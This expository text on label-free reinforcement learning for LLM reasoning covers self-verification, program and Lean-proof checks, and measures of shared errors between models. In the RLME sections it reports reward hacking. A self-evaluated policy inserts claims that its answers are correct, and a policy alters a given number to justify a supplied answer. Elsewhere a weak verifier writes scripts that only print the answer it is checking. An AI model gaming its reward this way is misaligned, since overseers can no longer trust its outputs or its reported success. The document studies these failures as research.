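Training a second model alongside the policy roughly doubles the memory and compute. Keeping one set of weights and changing only the prompt uses less of both. The model first solves a question, then checks its solution under a second prompt. This helps if checking an answer is easier than finding one, because the model may then reject some of its own wrong answers.

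### One training step of CoVerRL

Pan and colleagues built CoVerRL on this idea. One model acts as both the generator, which writes solutions, and the verifier, which judges them. Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator writes 32 solutions to a question, and the majority vote gives a draft label.
2. The verifier checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer. It reads the whole solution, goes through the steps and ends with a judgment of "correct" or "wrong".
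3. The question stays in the batch only if more than half of these judgments are "correct". Otherwise the model learns nothing from it in this step.
4. The verifier also checks a solution with the least common answer, as many times as it checked the majority answer.
5. After each judgment of "wrong", the generator writes six revised solutions, with the first solution and the criticism in its context.
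6. GRPO updates the shared weights on all of these outputs together.

Each output earns 1 point for the right format and 1 for matching its target. For solutions and revisions, the target is the majority answer. For judgments, the target is "correct" for the majority answer and "wrong" for the least common one. The verifier is trained by this vote and also filters the votes that train the generator.

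Under these rules, a judgment that rejects the majority answer never earns the accuracy point. If at least half of the judgments reject it, the question is dropped. Suppose the wrong answer 109 wins the vote on the continued-fraction question and six of eight judgments accept it. The question is kept, the six accepting judgments get an advantage of +0.58, and the two that correctly reject it get −1.73. The verifier can learn to reject popular mistakes only indirectly, from the flaws it finds in solutions with rare answers.

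### Results against majority voting

Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training set. At test time, the CoVerRL model can check its first attempt and revise it if the check fails. The scores are averages over MATH500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond:

| Policy | Majority vote, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
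| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points include the effect of the revisions. First attempts improve by 2.7 to 3.8 points, which better measures what the cleaner labels contribute.

CoVerRL also used a looser clipping rule, which lets the probability of rewarded tokens rise further in one update. Without this rule, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 34.4 on first attempts, only 1.3 points above majority voting. But majority voting collapsed when Pan and colleagues used the same rule with it, so part of CoVerRL's advantage may be that it tolerates faster learning.

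Their ablations on the same model help to locate the gain:

| Training method | First attempt, average |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.1 |
| Majority vote, without questions where the top answer has under 20% of votes | 35.2 |
| CoVerRL, verifier not trained | 33.4 |
| CoVerRL, no filtering | 34.6 |
| CoVerRL | 36.9 |

A simple threshold on the vote gives more than half of CoVerRL's gain, but its effect on label accuracy fades because the model's answers become more uniform and fewer questions fall below the threshold. An untrained verifier contributes almost nothing.

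The trained verifier improved steadily. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong majority answers it filtered out rose from about 22 to nearly 50 percent, while it discarded only about 5 percent of the correct ones. Label accuracy rose from 75 to 88 percent. If the vote were right 70 percent of the time, filtering at those final rates would raise label accuracy to about 82 percent, so some of the increase must come from better votes.

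On the test sets, the verifier's accuracy also rose sharply, but the raw figures need a baseline. A verifier that calls every solution correct is right as often as the generator is, and one that calls every solution wrong is right the rest of the time. The last column gives the better of these two rules for Qwen2.5-7B, assuming that the verifier judged the model's own first attempts:

| Benchmark | Verifier before training | Verifier after training | Same judgment every time, after training |
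|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| AMC | 30.9 | 70.9 | 52.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 58.8 | 85.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.7 | 58.4 | 63.8 |

On the two hardest benchmarks, the trained verifier is less accurate than rejecting every answer would be. Its judgments may still be useful there, because rejecting every answer can't separate right ones from wrong ones. Some of the skill also transfers to other solutions, since the three models gained 9.6 to 11.4 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers.

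### A slip it catches and a misconception it repeats

One of Pan and colleagues' published transcripts shows the strength and the weakness of using the same model to check answers. The problem is to find the angle between the lines $2x=3y=-z$ and $6x=-y=-4z$, which is 90 degrees. The generator sets $-4z=t$ but writes $z=t/4$ instead of $-t/4$. With the wrong sign, it gets a cosine of about −0.41 and an angle of 114.8 degrees, then answers 120.

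The verifier works through the problem again and makes the same sign mistake. But it also checks the final answer, 120 degrees, against the calculation. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, not the calculated −0.41, so the verifier rejects the solution. The revised solution has the right sign and gives 90. If the first solution had ended in 114.8, it would have matched the calculation, and the verifier might well have accepted it.

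The check can miss a misconception that the solver and verifier share. In the earlier example of Karen's 165-mile drive, suppose 20 of 32 solutions treat 3 hours and 40 minutes as 3.4 hours and get 48.5 miles per hour instead of 45. A verifier with the same misconception calculates 165/3.4 and also gets 48.5. Working backwards doesn't reveal the error, because 48.5 × 3.4 is about 165.

If seven of eight judgments accept the wrong answer, 48.5, it becomes the label, and the one judgment that correctly rejects it gets an advantage of −2.65. If the correct answer, 45, is the least common one, the update also trains the verifier to call it wrong.

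### Checking only where the vote is weak

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that a model's checks improve on its vote mainly when few rollouts agree. There, the labels chosen with a verifier were up to about 5 points more accurate than the majority vote. With moderate or strong agreement, the advantage disappeared. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore uses the verifier differently depending on the top answer's share of the vote:

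- **Below 40 percent:** The verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. If none passes, the model skips the question.
- **From 40 to 60 percent:** The majority answer is the label, with no checking.
- **60 percent or more:** The majority answer is the label and also trains the verifier. Solutions that match it earn a bonus if their length is unusual, which is meant to keep the solutions varied.

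Unlike CoVerRL, this method can replace a popular answer with a less popular one. Its verifier prompt contains only the question, the candidate answer and an instruction to substitute the answer back into the question, so the verifier can't copy a mistake from the written solution. But the method doesn't check the most widely shared mistakes. In the example with Karen, 48.5 has 62.5 percent of the votes and becomes the label without being checked.

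Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k and tested it on six benchmarks. On average, the model was right on a single attempt 42.5 percent of the time. The figure was 32.7 percent for majority voting, 37.8 percent for combining a moving teacher with paraphrases, and 45.6 percent for training with the answer key.

The verifier accounts for less than half of this gain. On the five benchmarks in the ablation, removing the length bonus lowers the average score from 42.3 to 37.0, and removing the verifier as well lowers it to 35.8. The verifier adds 5 points on AIME 2025, but AMC and GPQA-Diamond scores are slightly higher without it.

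### Using the judgment itself as the reward

In both of these methods, solutions still earn their reward by matching a label. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reward the judgment directly. An evaluator model reads the question and the solution, followed by a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward depends on the probability that it gives to "yes". If evaluator $j$ gives this answer to question $k$ with probability $p_{j,k}$, the reward is

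$$r=\sum_j v_j\sum_k w_k\log p_{j,k},$$

where the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$ are set by hand. With one evaluator, one question and weights of 1, a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.3 gives −1.20. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average. The method, RLME, needs no short final answer to compare, and its questions can be about the reasoning.

The evaluator was sometimes the policy itself and sometimes a separate model:

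| Experiment | Evaluator |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | The policy, with its current weights |
| Comparison of five policies | Frozen Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Comparison of evaluators | The policy, a frozen copy of it, or one of five other frozen models |
| Long training run | The policy |
| Panel of evaluators | The policy and three frozen models from other developers |
| Faithfulness to a supplied text | The policy, combined with ground-truth reward |

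The paper doesn't specify the evaluator for its remaining experiments, which test brevity, invented justifications and the effect of revealing some correct answers.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base with its own judgments of its solutions as the reward raised its GSM8K accuracy from about 30 to over 90 percent, close to the result of training with ground-truth reward. Much of the gain may come from better formatting, because under the evaluation prompt an answer counts as incorrect if its format makes it impossible to find.

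The comparison of evaluators most directly tests whether a separate model does better. Changing the evaluator while keeping the policy fixed made less difference than changing the policy had in the other comparison. The current policy and its frozen copy did about equally well as evaluators. With two of the separate models, SmolLM3 and Gemma, accuracy peaked and then declined. On these easy problems, a separate evaluator had no clear advantage. The comparison didn't include separate models that learn together, as in Co-RL.

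In the long training run with self-evaluation, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model began adding statements to its solutions that the answer was correct. In one example, Danny has ordered \$15 of food and needs to reach \$18 for free delivery. The model gives 12 as the answer before calculating anything, writes that his order comes to \$18, and then calculates 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The correct answer is 3.

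The panel of four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, so the policy must have found solutions that misled several different models. Revealing the correct answer to the evaluator on 1 percent of the training questions largely prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

The wording of the question put to the evaluator can also change what the policy learns. In one experiment, the prompt included the correct answer during training and a random answer at test time. Policies trained for correct answers tended to justify whatever answer they were given. In one problem, the monthly downloads are 60, 180 and 126, for a total of 366. The policy changed 126 to 300 to reach the 540 in its prompt. Rentschler and Roberts then asked the evaluator whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct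 one. A policy trained this way was right over 80 percent of the time despite the random answers.

In training for faithfulness to a supplied text, adding self-evaluation to the ground-truth reward raised accuracy from 61.8 to 70.4 percent on FaithEval, where the text contradicts common knowledge. It also lowered average accuracy on ordinary reading-comprehension questions from 62.1 to 57.0 percent.

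### What the two roles share

Changing the prompt can expose a mistake that a second calculation would find, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that exactly one of two untrained models solved a problem 29 to 31 percent of the time when the models came from different families, and 19 to 25 percent of the time when they were copies of the same model. Identical copies differ only through random sampling, so the second figure is a baseline that a new prompt would have to beat.

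Agents that discuss a question can also share biases. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trains models on the consensus agents reach in debate. It reports a 23.7 percent gain in accuracy on MATH, but notes among its limitations that the method could amplify existing biases.

Sharing weights also allows a failure in one role to spread to the other. When Pan and colleagues used a different optimiser and didn't balance the judgments on majority and minority answers, the verifier learned to reject almost every solution. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero, and its first attempts then collapsed too. In another run, they removed the verifier's extended reasoning, and within 100 steps its checks had shrunk from over 500 tokens to little more than a verdict.

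Keeping the verifier fixed avoids this kind of drift, but it can make training less effective. In Li and colleagues' experiments, freezing the verifier lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.2 to 9.8 percent. Pan and colleagues' method lost nearly all of its gain without verifier training. Freezing the evaluator made little difference in RLME, however, probably because RLME never rewards good judgments and so doesn't directly train the current policy as an evaluator.

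## Checking worded solutions against programs and formal proofs

A model that checks its own solution does the arithmetic itself and may repeat the same mistake. If it also writes a program, an interpreter does the arithmetic, and the check compares the program's output with the final answer of the worded solution.

### One word problem in two formats

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The number of loaves left is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

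Suppose a worded solution has the right plan but omits the carry when adding 93 and 39, giving 122 instead of 132. Its final answer is then 200 − 122 + 6 = 84. A program with the same plan, `print(200 - 93 - 39 + 6)`, prints 74, so comparing the two answers reveals the error.

Suppose the model subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them. The worded solution then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, as in a real model output that Gao and colleagues report. If the program makes the same mistake, it runs `200 - 93 - 39 - 6` and also prints 62. The two formats then agree on a wrong answer, even though neither contains an arithmetic error.

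The errors a program can catch depend on what it is written from. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of logical and arithmetic errors, has GPT-4o translate each worded solution into Python without correcting its flaws. Such a program can expose only bad arithmetic. A program written from the question alone might also avoid a misreading of the question in the worded solution, but it will disagree with that solution more often. In *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems* (2023), models solved each problem once with numbers and once with symbols, and the two results had the same value only about half the time. The study tried to increase agreement by showing the model its numeric solution first, but this also makes the second attempt less independent.

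### Programs and tests as a way to choose answers

These checks began as ways to get better answers from a model without training it. Gao and colleagues prompted Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, to write its reasoning as a program, and had Python calculate the answer. This solved 72.0 percent of GSM8K, compared with 65.6 percent when Codex reasoned in words. On a version with numbers of up to seven digits, the programs solved 61.2 percent and worded reasoning solved 23.1 percent. Gao and colleagues also compared 25 pairs of worded solutions to the original and large-number versions of a question. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the main problem was probably arithmetic.

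A majority vote over 40 samples shrinks the gap on GSM8K from 6.4 points to 2.4 (80.4 against 78.0), because the vote already removes many random errors. A program helps most when the arithmetic is so hard that the model usually gets it wrong.

MathPrompter (Imani, Du and Shrivastava, 2023) accepts an answer only if an algebraic expression and a Python function agree. It replaces the numbers in a question with variables, asks the model to write both formulas, and evaluates them on several sets of random numbers. If the results match, it inserts the original numbers. This raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, from 78.7 to 92.5 percent. Random inputs make it unlikely that two different formulas match by coincidence. They don't help with the bakery misreading, because two formulas that both subtract the returned loaves match on every input.

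When the answer is a program, there is no final number to compare. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has one model write both solutions and tests, then runs every solution on every test. Solutions that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is the number of solutions times the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, two solutions that pass the same three tests score 6, and one solution that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the two.

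For the strongest Codex model, this raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. Grouping solutions only by their outputs reached 55.1 percent, so the expected results in the generated tests add information beyond agreement among programs. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike, an assumption that fails when the model repeatedly misreads an exercise in the same way.

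CodeT remains a method for choosing answers. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reuses its agreement rule to discard bad tests, and *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline. Using CodeT's score as a training reward would add a risk, because a policy that writes both the solutions and the tests could raise the score by writing tests so easy that every program passes.

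### Extra votes for answers that a program confirms

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses execution during training. It keeps the TTRL setup of Zuo and colleagues but changes how the vote counts the rollouts:

1. A verifier, usually a separate 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, reads the question and one rollout and writes a Python program. Its prompt tells it to recalculate the answer from the question and to use the rollout only as a hint.
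2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. If the output equals the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes, with $\omega=5$ in the best setting. Otherwise it gets one vote.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and every rollout that matches it earns 1, whether or not it was verified itself.

Suppose five of eight rollouts on the bakery question answer 62 and three answer 74, and a rollout confirmed by a program counts as five votes. If programs confirm two of the 74s and one of the 62s, then 74 gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes and 62 gets 5 + 4 = 9. The correct answer, 74, becomes the label even though fewer rollouts gave it. If the verifier misreads the question in the same way as one more of the rollouts that answer 62, and so confirms it, 62 gets 13 votes and becomes the label instead.

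The method scored higher than majority voting for all five models on all three benchmarks. As in TTRL, each model trained on the test questions without their answers.

| Policy | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, tool | MATH500, vote | MATH500, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
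| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and 5 points on AIME is one and a half problems. The consistency of the gains across 15 comparisons is better evidence than any single row.

The verifier is surprisingly inaccurate. On rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its verdicts were right 73.2 percent of the time, but only 39.4 percent of the rollouts it confirmed were correct. It confirmed 51.5 percent of all correct rollouts. These figures imply that about 21 percent of the rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right more often, about 79 percent of the time.

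Its verdicts still help because it confirms wrong rollouts less often than correct ones, about 21 percent of the time. With five votes per verified rollout, a correct rollout gets about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.8. A correct answer can then beat a wrong one up to about 1.7 times as common, provided the false confirmations aren't concentrated on the most popular wrong answer. These error rates also explain why discarding all unverified rollouts worked less well than giving verified ones extra weight.

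Running code accounts for about half of the gain over majority voting on AIME for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Majority voting scored 15.8, a verifier that judged rollouts without running code scored 18.3, and running the code raised this to 20.8. When the policy wrote its own checking programs, it reached only 16.7, perhaps because a model specialised in mathematics writes poor code. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct achieved almost the full gain when they checked their own work.

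It also matters where the tool is used. In another experiment, the policy could run code inside its rollouts, and the label was a majority vote over the results. This did worse than ordinary majority voting because, according to the paper, coding errors then mix with reasoning errors and the vote reinforces both.

The same check can choose answers at test time without any training. A tool-verified vote over 16 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 on AIME, the same as the trained model did with a single answer. The vote was slightly better on AMC (51.5 against 50.9), but the trained model was far ahead on MATH500 (74.6 against 65.5). On the harder sets, AIME and AMC, the main benefit of training was therefore to reach about the same accuracy with fewer tokens, since the vote uses 59 times as many per question.

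### Rounding, failed programs and unsuitable questions

The published rule requires the program's output to equal the rollout's answer, but anyone implementing it has to decide what counts as equal. A worded solution might end in 109/33 while the program prints 3.303030303, and a plain text comparison would fail to match them. Exact fractions or a symbolic algebra library solve the problem for many competition questions. Where decimals are unavoidable, a relative tolerance of one in a million allows for rounding errors. A tolerance of 1 percent is too loose, because it would accept 141 when the answer is 142. If the question asks for a rounded answer, both results need the same rounding before they are compared.

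A program that crashes or times out gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* leaves such a rollout with its single vote, which seems sensible when the model writing the programs is weak. Counting crashes separately from mismatches is still useful, since many crashes point to a bad verifier, while many mismatches may point to a bad policy.

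A program can also run without checking anything. A verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters wrote many scripts that contained some reasoning in comments and then printed the rollout's own answer. Others were endless comments and didn't run. A policy of the same size trained with this verifier averaged 14.3, below the 15.7 from majority voting. Rejecting scripts that only print a constant would remove the crudest of these false confirmations.

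Some questions don't suit a short program. A search through a million integers doesn't prove a claim about all integers, and a request for an explanation has no output to compare. Logic puzzles may need a solver instead of Python. On puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, the verifier wrote logical constraints for a solver, and accuracy rose from 52.1 to 78.5 percent, while majority voting lowered it to 48.6. For programming tasks, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that the reward has to compare what programs do, because equivalent programs can look completely different.

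### JURY-RL lets a proof decide

Tool verification still pays for the most popular answer when no program confirms anything. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, reward the winner of the vote only if there is a formal proof that it is correct. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. One training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts, and the majority vote proposes an answer.
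2. A language model translates the question and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, with up to eight attempts.
3. Another model compares the candidate statements with the original question and selects one that it judges faithful.
4. A third model tries to prove the statement, up to 16 times, and Lean checks each proof.
5. If a proof succeeds, rollouts with the proposed answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0.
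6. If none succeeds, all eight rollouts get a reward from a fallback rule called ResZero.

The three helper models have 32 billion parameters each, so the method needs no answer key but does need a lot of outside ability.

ResZero sets the voted answer aside and holds a vote among the others. Let $\alpha$ be the voted answer's share of the rollouts. For a rollout $i$ with any other answer, let $z_i$ be the share of the *remaining* dissenting rollouts that agree with it, and let $\bar u$ be the average of these values. The rewards are

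$$r_i = \alpha\,(z_i-\bar u) + c\alpha^2 \ \text{ for the other answers,} \qquad r_i = -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 \ \text{ for the voted answer.}$$

The constant $c$, set to 0.01, controls the penalty on the voted answer. The terms with $\alpha^2$ make the eight rewards add up to zero.

In the continued-fraction example, 109 wins the vote with four rollouts, the correct answer 142 has three, and 33 has one. A faithful statement that $m+n=109$ has no proof, so ResZero applies. Each rollout with 142 agrees with two of the other three dissenters, so $z=2/3$. The rollout with 33 agrees with none, so $z=0$, and the average is 0.5. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are:

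| Answer | Rollouts | Majority vote | ResZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | −1 | +0.84 |
| 109 | 4 | +1 | −0.02 |
| 33 | 1 | −1 | −2.42 |

The rule works here because the correct answer came second, but it does badly when the vote is right and the proof attempt fails. If seven rollouts correctly answer 142 and one answers 33, the wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38. The small $c$ doesn't reduce these advantages, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the overall size of the rewards.

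### How often no proof is found

Chen and colleagues tracked the proof attempts while training Qwen2.5-7B. Verification was inconclusive on 47.0 percent of questions at the start, 40.0 percent at checkpoint 100 and 29.3 percent at checkpoint 400. Over the same period, the vote's accuracy rose from 50.9 to 67.9 percent.

On the training set, the Lean pipeline accepted 88.0 percent of correct answers. If that rate held throughout, the vote was right on about 13 percent of the inconclusive questions at the start and about 28 percent at the end. ResZero therefore penalises correct answers on a growing share of the questions it handles.

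When the vote was wrong, roughly 80 percent of the groups contained no correct rollout. On those questions, ResZero can only move probability from one wrong answer to another. It probably helps mainly by keeping the answers varied, which prevents the unanimous votes that precede collapse. Submitting the top two or three answers for proof instead of one barely changed accuracy, as expected if the correct answer is usually absent when the vote is wrong.

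### JURY-RL's results and an accidental measure of noise

The policies trained on the MATH questions. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Labels swapped between paraphrases | 34.74 | 30.48 | 41.26 |
| Answers from a 72B model as labels | 35.13 | 32.00 | 41.82 |
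| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| JURY-RL, no reward without a proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| JURY-RL, majority reward without a proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL beats majority voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points and roughly matches training with the answer key. For the two smaller policies, asking a 72-billion-parameter model for the answers works about as well as JURY-RL. On Qwen2.5-7B, the tie with the answer key depends on including tests outside mathematics. The five mathematics scores average 46.9 for JURY-RL and 48.4 for the answer key, although a summary table in the same paper lists 48.1 for JURY-RL and 46.6 for the answer key.

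The variant in the second-last row rewards the majority answer with or without a proof, so it is the same as plain majority voting. The two rows should differ only by chance or by the choice of checkpoint, yet they differ by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues conclude from the variant's worse results that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but a difference between two identical rules doesn't support that. Part of the spread comes from the instability of majority voting, so JURY-RL's own scores may be less noisy. A lead of one or two points from single runs is still weak evidence.

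The gain in variety looks more distinctive. When models had several attempts at each mathematics problem, the share they solved at least once was on average 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher after training with JURY-RL than after training with the answer key. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B directly on the test questions, and it averaged 49.8 percent with JURY-RL and 46.2 percent with majority voting.

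Proof search slows training. A step that took 100 seconds with an answer key took about 300 when every proposed answer was new. Steps get faster later in the run because the policy repeats earlier answers, whose results are already stored.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Running a program guarantees that the printed number follows from the code, and a Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement is true, but neither guarantees that the code or statement means the same as the question. JURY-RL's pipeline was right on 84.5 percent of the answers it verified on its training questions. Lean doesn't accept false statements, so nearly all of the remaining 15.5 percent must come from bad translations or errors in the answer key. A 72B model that judged answers directly was right on 75.9 percent of those it accepted. The proofs therefore improve on direct judging, but by less than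 one might expect from formal proof.

In one of the paper's sample problems, omitting a single word from the translation could make a wrong answer provable. The problem asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ for positive $x$ and $y$ with $3x+4y<72$, which is 1152. If the translation left out "positive", there would be no maximum, because large negative values of $x$ and $y$ make the expression arbitrarily large. The published Lean statement uses the supremum, which Lean's mathematics library defines as 0 for an unbounded set of real numbers. A valid Lean proof could therefore show that the answer is 0, which is also what a collapsed policy puts in its answer box.

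The model that compares the statement with the question is supposed to catch such omissions. On MATH500, 87.7 percent of the statements it approved were faithful. The translator also does worse on harder problems, producing a valid Lean statement for 95.4 percent of MATH500 problems but only 66.7 percent of AIME 2025 problems. Questions without a statement go to ResZero. But a valid statement can still be unfaithful, and a wrong answer can then earn the full reward.

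## Measuring whether the views share errors

All of these schemes work better when the two views make different mistakes. Checking this before training requires only sampling each view's answers to a small set of questions with known answers and counting the shared mistakes.

### Two candidate peers on 100 questions

Suppose a policy and two candidate peers, B and C, answer the same 100 questions. Each answer should be a majority vote over as many rollouts as the labels will use in training. In these invented counts, the policy is right on 60 questions and each peer on 55:

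| Outcome | Policy and B | Policy and C |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 37 |
| Only the policy right | 15 | 23 |
| Only the peer right | 10 | 18 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 18 | 19 |

Peers B and C would each supply correct labels 55 percent of the time, but C's labels would correct the policy more often. On the 40 questions that the policy gets wrong, C is right on 18 and B on 10. B repeats the policy's wrong answer on 12 of those questions, and C on 3. However, C mislabels 23 questions that the policy gets right, while B mislabels 15. These wrong labels do no direct harm if none of the policy's rollouts match them.

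*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which both views give the same answer, right or wrong. The policy's raw agreement is 57 percent with B and 40 percent with C. These figures are hard to interpret alone because accurate models often agree by both being right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are independent. *Agreement on errors* covers only the questions that both views get wrong. The policy and B give the same wrong answer on 12 of 30 such questions (40 percent), and the policy and C do so on 3 of 22 (14 percent).

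If their errors were independent, the policy and either peer would both be wrong on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18 percent of the questions, but the table shows 30 percent for B and 22 percent for C. *Error consistency* measures this excess on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that the two views are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The policy and B are both right or both wrong on 75 of the 100 questions, and independence predicts 51, so their error consistency is (75 − 51)/(100 − 51) = 0.49. For the policy and C, it is 0.16.

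This measure has a flaw, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Their own measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the same form but counts matching answers:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

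Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer. On multiple-choice questions, it is computed from the probabilities each model assigns to the options. The chance level, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement expected from two independent models that have the same accuracies as the real pair and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. On open-ended questions, unrelated mistakes rarely match, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is roughly the probability that both models are right, which is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 in the example. B then scores 0.36 and C scores 0.10.

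Hard questions make both views fail, but a shared misconception makes them fail with the same answer, and an agreement reward then reinforces it. Liu models the two effects separately. For two models of accuracy $a$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the formula gives the share of questions on which both fall for the same tempting mistake as

$$s^2\big[(1-a)^2+\rho\,a(1-a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the probability that a wrong answer is the tempting one. At 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, both models are wrong on 10.4 percent of questions. If half of all mistakes are the tempting one, both give it on 2.6 percent of questions. If only a tenth are, the share is 0.1 percent.

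How often models share errors depends heavily on the type of question. Liu's four large models all gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 0.4 percent of MATH500, 3.0 percent of GPQA-Diamond and 14.3 percent of MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the last figure to the multiple-choice format, which allows only a few wrong answers.

With 100 questions, these counts are rough. The difference between 12 shared wrong answers and 3 is probably real, but the difference between 12 and 8 could easily be luck. It also helps to count the wrong answers the policy shares with a fresh set of its own samples, because any useful peer should share fewer.

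### Counts from real pairs before training

Before their Co-RL experiments, Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 500 MATH problems, sampling one answer per model. As reported earlier, exactly one model in a pair was right on 29 to 31 percent of problems when the models came from different families (with one pair at 32.8) and on 19 to 25 percent when they were copies of one model. For pairs of different Qwen models, the figure was about 24 percent, so by this measure they were hardly more different than two samples from one model.

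The table shows five partners for Qwen2.5-3B, with all figures given as percentages of the 500 problems. The middle column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that Qwen's own accuracy is 51.6 percent in every pairing.

| Partner | Exactly one right | Only the partner right | Both wrong, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, new samples | 22.0 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.2 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
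| MiniCPM3-4B | 29.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2 | 11.4 | 2.4 |

Phi and Llama tie in the "exactly one right" column, which Yang and colleagues emphasise, but they would make very different teachers. Llama is right on about 11 percent of problems that Qwen gets wrong, and Phi on only about 4 percent. When Phi and Qwen disagree, Phi is usually wrong. The "exactly one right" figure can therefore be high just because one model is weak.

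A second sample from Qwen corrects the first about as often as Llama does. This is partly because single samples contain a lot of random error, which the policy's own majority vote would already remove, so comparing majority votes would be a fairer test of what a partner adds. Llama's clearer advantage is that it repeats Qwen's wrong answer on 12 problems, while a second Qwen sample repeats it on 22. The gap is larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which shares 9 wrong answers with Llama-3.1-8B and 26 with a second sample of its own.

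When both models in these pairings with Qwen2.5-3B and 7B got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 6 to 20 percent of the time. This is encouraging for agreement rewards on mathematics, although these models hadn't yet started learning from each other.

### Lower agreement and larger gains

Yang and colleagues also tracked how often the two models' majority votes agreed during training. By the end, agreement averaged 79.8 percent for pairs from the same family, 68.4 percent for pairs from different families, and 60.4 percent when one model in a mixed pair also read rewritten questions. Across twelve runs (four models in three settings), those with lower agreement tended to gain more over majority voting (correlation 0.88).

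That correlation doesn't show that disagreement itself helps. A partner that wrote random numbers would disagree with the policy on nearly every open-ended question, and the policy would learn nothing from it. On questions with four options, a random partner would disagree 75 percent of the time, and its labels would be right only by chance. Disagreement is useful when the partner is right, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish those cases from the rest.

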